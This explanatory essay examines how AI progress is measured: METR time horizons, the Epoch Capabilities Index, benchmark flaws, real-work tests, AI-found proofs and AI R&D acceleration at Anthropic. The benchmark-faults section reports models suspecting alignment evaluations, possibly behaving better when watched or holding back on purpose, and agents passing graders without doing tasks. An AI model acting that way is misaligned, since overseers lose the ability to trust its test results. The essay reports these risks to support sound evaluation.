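Errors of this size are plausible because few people have been timed on the longest tasks. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The times in the November suite are also mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. When METR (2026) compared some earlier estimates with actual times, about 80% were within a factor of four.

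It isn't clear whether the errors make the horizons too high or too low overall. The longest listed task times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the right reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. But METR averages only the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people who tried and failed raises horizons by 28–47%.

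Even with a perfect starting point, the extrapolation could fail for several reasons:

- *The growth rate could change.* In METR's January figures, the doubling time was about 197 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. If the recent speed came from multiplying the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, growth could slow when that becomes too expensive. It could also speed up if AI makes AI research much faster.
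- *The mix of tasks affects the result.* METR changed its suite in January, adding 73 tasks and removing 15. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also changed its testing software, but most of the movement came from the tasks and from random noise.
- *Equal multiples of time may not be equally hard steps.* Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for an AI depends on human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks of 160 hours could lie on another flat stretch or on a steep one.

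The choice of a 50% threshold also matters. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. Part of that gap arose because a few failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve too shallow. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though its results were now strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

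The philosopher Toby Ord considers a simpler model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours could then do nearly nine hours of work with 80% reliability, but only about 23 minutes with 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would need many more very short tasks. So a company that needs near-certainty can't learn much from the 50% horizon.

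### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model capability that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch can't simply average them. Instead, it estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how quickly scores on each benchmark rise as models improve. It chooses the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since two players who have never played each other can be compared through common opponents.

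The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score.

According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability improved by about 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so at 14 points a year the record should have reached about 168 in November. The actual record was about six points higher. That difference is well outside the noise, but many smaller gains are not. For example, Fable 5 took the record in June by 0.8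 points, while the 90% interval around its score was more than six points wide.

Epoch AI also found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. It found a similar change in METR's horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. These probably explain the faster growth, though the timing alone can't confirm it.

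The size of the speed-up depends on the scale used to measure it. Expanding the top of the ECI and compressing the bottom would preserve every model's rank but could turn a steady rise into an acceleration. Human time looks like a more natural unit, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a problem here too. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. Frontier models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch within a year, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. It can't explain the growth since then, because horizons are now well past half an hour. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, avoids the choice of tasks but doesn't translate directly into what a model can do.

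There is strong evidence that models have kept improving quickly, but not that progress has sped up by an exact percentage.

### Where benchmark scores go wrong

METR's horizons and the ECI both inherit the faults of the tests they are based on. Some of these faults make progress look larger than it is, and others smaller.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so readers usually can't tell whether one model's small lead over another is luck. Many benchmarks were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning, without a settled definition of it. About 27% used convenient material, such as questions from human exams. Exams that forbid calculators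 tend to use easy numbers, so a model could do well on them and still fail with harder numbers. Weak construct validity usually makes progress look larger, because people mistake success on a narrow test for a broad ability. It can also make progress look smaller if a model's answer is correct but loses marks for something incidental, such as its format.

Leaked questions inflate scores more directly. Benchmark questions and answers posted on the internet may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then recall the answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular public set. Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, though the frontier models of the time showed little sign of the effect.

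METR did a similar check by dropping the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects the horizon fell because the model is unusually good at optimising AI code, which a handful of the public tasks involve. If so, the drop is evidence more of how much a few tasks can change a horizon than of leakage.

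A benchmark is saturated when models get nearly everything right. After that, a better model can't score much higher, so progress looks smaller than it is. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives an example. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Fable 5 then scored 88%, and GPT-6 Astra's score in September left later models almost no room to improve. METR ran into the same problem in May, when it warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite had too few long tasks.

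Before a benchmark saturates, it can exaggerate progress. If many of its problems are about equally hard, a model just below that level needs only a slight improvement to go from failing most of them to solving most. A jump from 10% to 88% can therefore come from a smaller improvement than it suggests.

Researchers also favour tasks that a computer can grade, because they are cheap to run and leave no room for argument about the score. Ord points out that METR's original tasks were all of this kind, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. AI is therefore improving fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks overstate its progress across work in general. In a METR study from 2025, code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a small set of real software tasks, but none of it was ready to use without changes. An agent may also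 pass the grader without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them.

Models that suspect they are being tested can also distort measures of progress. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will look safer than it is and progress on alignment will look larger, while a model that holds back on purpose will look less capable than it is. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model does either, but it makes good results on safety tests harder to trust.

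Safeguards can also lower a score. When Claude Fable 5's filters flagged a question, evaluators using ordinary developer access got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or handle by passing the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score reflects the answers a customer would get, but it understates what Fable 5 could do without the filters. Someone worried about a stolen or unfiltered model needs to know that unfiltered capability.

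These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. For routine coding or mathematics, saturation probably makes the latest models look more alike than they are. For office work, the bias towards easily graded tasks is probably the larger error, so benchmarks overstate the models' abilities.

### Scoring progress toward AGI directly

GPT-4 scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of AGI, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. At that rate, about one point a month, a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

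This forecast relies on only two scores, and curves of almost any shape can fit them. Each score is also an average, which hides the weakest area. A system with full marks in nine of the ten areas and no ability to form long-term memories would score 90%, even though it would remember nothing from one working day to the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a weakness by relying on a strength. For example, they can paste a long record of past work into a model's input each time, which looks like memory but is slow and takes a lot of computing power. The lowest of the ten scores is therefore probably more informative than the total. Newer models have improved in some of these areas, but ARC Prize's games, on which Astra did well, test learning within one session, not whether the model would remember anything a week later.

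### Tests of real work

A more direct approach is to give models the work that people are paid to do. In October 2025, the *Remote Labor Index* by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed, such as designing a product or editing a video. The best agent did only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. That result is over a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

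Hong (2026) describes a much newer test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Epoch itself gave six models real tasks from its own work. None, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organisation, and its research tasks aren't typical of the economy. But these were the best public models available in November 2026, and Epoch also produced the scores that rank them so highly.

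METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI hype, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

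Even so, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to tell how quickly models will improve on them.

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the horizon on those tasks is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from the same models' ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

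Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's tests. One extrapolated figure for the frontier in September is 26.7 hours, apparently at 80% reliability. METR's own measurement in November was about as long, but at only 50% reliability, and 80% horizons are much shorter. Employees may also give AI some tasks that are impossible or badly explained, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may be further ahead.

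The objections narrow the gap but probably don't close it. OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

METR had given reasons to expect something like this. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a new hire or freelancer could start on them straight away. An experienced employee knows why an old system works as it does, which colleague to ask, and what their boss will reject. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It found similar exponential growth in horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

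The finance ministry therefore can't use any single horizon to predict when unemployment will rise. It would learn more by picking about twenty tasks from jobs it cares about, having experienced staff judge the results without knowing who or what produced them, and repeating the exercise every few months. The ministry could then see whether AI can do the work now and use the trend to estimate how long it has to prepare. Checkable tests and 50% horizons are a much better guide to the danger of cyberattacks, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it hasn't.

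### From the Erdős claim to the proofs of 2026

Benchmarks compare models on the same tasks, whereas a breakthrough is a single event, usually announced by someone with an interest in the result. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of these open questions. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems, where "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025), and Weil deleted the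 post.

The search was useful because some of these papers were obscure and hard to match to the problems. But it was evidence of skill at finding proofs in the literature, which is a different ability from inventing them.

Seven months later, an internal OpenAI model did invent one. The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number can grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. The model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

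On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even if everything starts out smooth. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer checked it line by line.

Bloom's correction in the Erdős episode showed that one announcement was false, but it was only weak evidence about what the next models could do. Anyone who concluded from the episode that AI couldn't do original mathematics would have been wrong within a year.

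### Checking an announcement

These cases suggest a short procedure for anyone who has to decide how seriously to take such a claim.

1. *Read the exact statement.* OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force. The official prize problem allows such a force, so the proof does solve it. But the version with no force was a separate question until November, when the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof made with a lot of help from AI.
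2. *Look for an earlier answer.* Ask a specialist, and don't rely on a list of open problems. An email to Bloom would have prevented the October 2025 mistake.
3. *Find out who or what checked the result.* Nine independent experts are good evidence. A computer check is better evidence that every step follows, though a person must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.
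4. *Ask what went into it.* This includes the computing power, the guidance from people, and earlier work that the AI may have built on. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work with Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.
5. *Ask how many problems the AI attempted.* Solving one famous problem out of five is much more impressive than solving one out of five thousand, and companies rarely announce their failures.

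The answers to the last two questions don't affect whether a theorem is true, but they do affect what can be inferred about how capable the AI is and how soon it could do the same elsewhere. If ten thousand agents ran for 88 hours each, for instance, the proof took up to 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running continuously for about a century. At least until the cost falls, that much computing is justifiable only for a famous problem.

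The procedure works less well outside mathematics. A claim that an AI has discovered a drug may take years of trials to check, and a claim about AGI has no agreed statement to read. In such cases, a ministry may have to act before anyone can finish step 3.

### What solving famous problems does not show

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

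This is an objection about construct validity. The proxy worked well for people because someone who solved a problem that had resisted everyone for decades had usually found a new idea that others could learn and use elsewhere. A correct proof from thousands of agents may contain such an idea, but its correctness alone doesn't show that it does, and checking the proof by computer doesn't make it easier to understand.

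The medallists are concerned about the health of mathematics, but their point also limits what the proofs imply about AGI. People had already chosen these problems and stated them precisely, and a wrong answer wasted only computing power. Much valuable work consists of deciding which problems are worth solving, often with no way to check the choice for years. METR's evaluation-design task is a small test of that ability, and the best model's result on it was only borderline.

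The proofs are still impressive. They show that these systems can do more than repeat what people have already written, and they suggest that AI may soon be very strong at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks make up much of software, cybersecurity and chip design, and some of AI research.

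## Trials and laboratory records of how much AI speeds up research

AI progress may speed up if AI is becoming good at parts of AI research. AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the development of better AI. At a factor of two, a company achieves in one year what would have taken two years without AI assistance.

How much AI speeds up research probably matters more than any other quantity for whether AGI could arrive suddenly. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the 2025 pace of research. If research goes twice as fast, AGI is five years away. If research starts at twice the 2025 pace and the pace then doubles every year, because each generation of AI is better at building the next, AGI is only about 26 months away. In that case, a finance ministry that planned around the 2025 pace would expect AGI almost eight years too late. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts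 of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

Those later doublings are not guaranteed. New ideas may get harder to find, and writing code faster doesn't reduce the number of chips an experiment needs, so AI assistance might only keep progress at its usual rate. A forecaster can also easily count the same acceleration twice, because the recent growth in METR's time horizons already includes the effect of any help AI has given so far. A forecast based on that growth would leave out only further acceleration.

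### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran the best-known experiment on this subject, using the AI tools of February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had about a million lines of code each and strict standards for accepting changes. The trial went as follows:

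1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that job.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported how long it took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

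Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished tasks, but AI can increase both without increasing the work accomplished, for example by writing longer code. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly choosing which ones could be done with AI. Earlier laboratory experiments used artificial tasks. One found a 56% speedup at building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the models' training data.

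In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers forecast 76 minutes with it, and after the study they estimated 80. The measured result corresponds to 119 minutes. Forecasts that METR collected from experts in economics and machine learning were further off, at 61 and 62 minutes.

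Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown and evidence against six, and the other ten remained unclear. One participant later described a habit that had used up much of the time AI saved in everyday work. While the AI was running, the developer would look at social media and stay there long after it had finished. (The same developer claimed to have been more disciplined during the trial.)

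Becker and colleagues warned at the time against treating the 19% figure as a description of AI coding tools in general, as people still do. They wrote that AI might well help in other settings, and that later models might speed up developers even in the setting they studied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and the best public models now reach 27 hours, so the trial provides very little evidence about what current tools do for programmers.

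The error in the developers' beliefs is more relevant today. They had just worked both with and without AI, yet they misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. This doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every later self-report, because fewer than half of these developers had used Cursor before, and people with a year of practice may judge their own speed differently, perhaps better.

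### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they were inconclusive. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

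METR considers these numbers only very weak evidence because of who took part and what they worked on. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, and some stayed out of the trial for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some jobs because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people and jobs for which AI probably helped most.

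Some developers also found it hard to say how much time a job had taken, because they set an AI agent to work on it and did something else while they waited.

METR thinks the estimates probably understate the true speedup, and that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in the first trial. The refusals are some evidence for this, although programmers may also prefer working with AI because it is less tiring. Randomised trials are usually the best way to find out whether a tool works, but they get harder to run as people come to depend on it. METR's ideas for fixing this include shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and setting everyone the same tasks.

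### What technical workers report about themselves

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The group included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students.

The survey measured speed and value separately. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken two days by hand. The work goes much faster, but it adds little value if the project hardly needed the chart. METR asked how much faster people did their tasks, and asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become. For instance, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

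The median answer for speed was 3 times. The medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. On one value question, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

These answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

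The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a large gain from AI, but METR treats it as weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and employers capture most of the value of their employees' work.

Higher productivity among individual workers is also only one of the factors that speed up AI research. Finding out how fast frontier models are improving, and why, requires looking at the records of the companies that make them.

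### Anthropic's risk reports, February to August 2026

Anthropic publishes reports that rate the dangers of its models, including automated R&D, meaning AI that carries out research and development largely by itself. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR reviewed this argument and accepted the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the number of respondents, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR notes elsewhere that the company's staff surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer shifts the result by more than five percentage points.

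METR also had the more basic objection that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all of it. METR agreed with the "very low" rating only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also depended heavily on material the public couldn't see, such as internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

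In an April document released with its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress in any sustained way. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's August report, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, because models had saturated its best tests.

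The public version of the August report used the words "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

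The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate, but it mattered because Anthropic had tied a warning threshold to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

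### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a much larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its employees. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that an outside source was significant because most details about the technology and its risks had until then come from AI companies. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

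METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that the company hasn't released. METR compared how fast the scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
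|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using everything it saw | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that distribution can alone move the estimate anywhere between 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up at all, and 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

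METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The company also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any later growth look faster.

The unreleased models strengthen the case that the acceleration is real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic made its first Mythos model, followed by growth at the old rate. With the recent internal models added, the scores look much more like a lasting change, and the estimate rises from Anthropic's previously published 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model to when most employees got access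 to it.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

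If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra AI help, so AI has multiplied its pace by about 1.7. That isn't quite the total speedup from AI, because researchers were already getting some help from AI in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "about 2" could both be true, because Anthropic compares the present with a world without AI assistance, while METR compares it with an earlier period.

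One researcher at the company told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more of them. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, the average answer in October was that the best internal model made people about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if every answer were accurate, an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare instead of a week may still have to wait for chips or fail.

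Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away, and that METR found no bottleneck to prevent it. But METR also reported that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". A company could double its research speed by using AI to help people run more experiments, without being close to having AI that can decide which experiments to run. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which are probably the most important question here for anyone worried about AGI arriving suddenly.

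### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the company's algorithms have improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

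Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This concern is reasonable, and people who want slower progress should share it. A public account of how to double the pace of AI research might well help other developers do the same. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had a commercial interest in making this argument, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material would really have helped a rival. The company could instead show the evidence privately to officials who don't run AI companies.

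Publishing the redacted evidence would still leave questions open. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about parts of it. Mowshowitz believes that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published figures do. That seems likely, since METR's overall judgment is firmer than a range of 1.1 to 2.9 would justify, but readers have to trust METR on this.

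### Figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has proposed that AI companies regularly publish some of these numbers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes ways to measure how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

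The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027. However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these percentages. The figure also depends on what counts as leading, and on how much weight the company gives a routine engineering job compared with the choice of a new training method. Even if AI led 90% of the work by volume, the 10% still done by people could determine the pace.

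According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that such figures are a poor guide to the pace of research. AI wrote most of its production code too, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant acceleration (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

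A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). This may still be consistent with the earlier report. AI could be contributing a great deal while something else slows progress, such as a shrinking supply of easy improvements, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The situation may also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely than the report did. Nobody outside the company has published an assessment like METR's that could show which explanation is right.

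### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is easier to count than research, and in a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated what this increase might imply about how much research each person gets done.

Kwa's simplest model combines two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing:

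research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold while the other half of the work stays the same, output rises by a factor of only √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa finds that the estimated rise in research output hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift most of their time to other work, and coding would have to be about 23 times faster per hour for total code to rise eightfold. Output would then rise by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, which would need to be only about four times faster, and output would rise by a factor of 3.1. The estimate is this stable only when the increase in code is close to eightfold.

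AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central guess is about 2.5.

The result assumes that a line of code is worth roughly what it used to be, which is where most of the objections come in:

- *AI writes longer code.* In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-era code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.
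- *People write code they barely need.* Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. One programmer who replied to the note said that AI made it cheaper to test product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.
- *People may use their time badly.* Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. Writing code with AI can be fun, and managers can easily see how much code somebody has produced, so people may write more than they should. Some of it also goes into products and not into research.

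Nate Rush, also at METR, combined two of these objections. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. In Kwa's simplest model, an increase of that size would make a researcher only about 1.6 times as productive.

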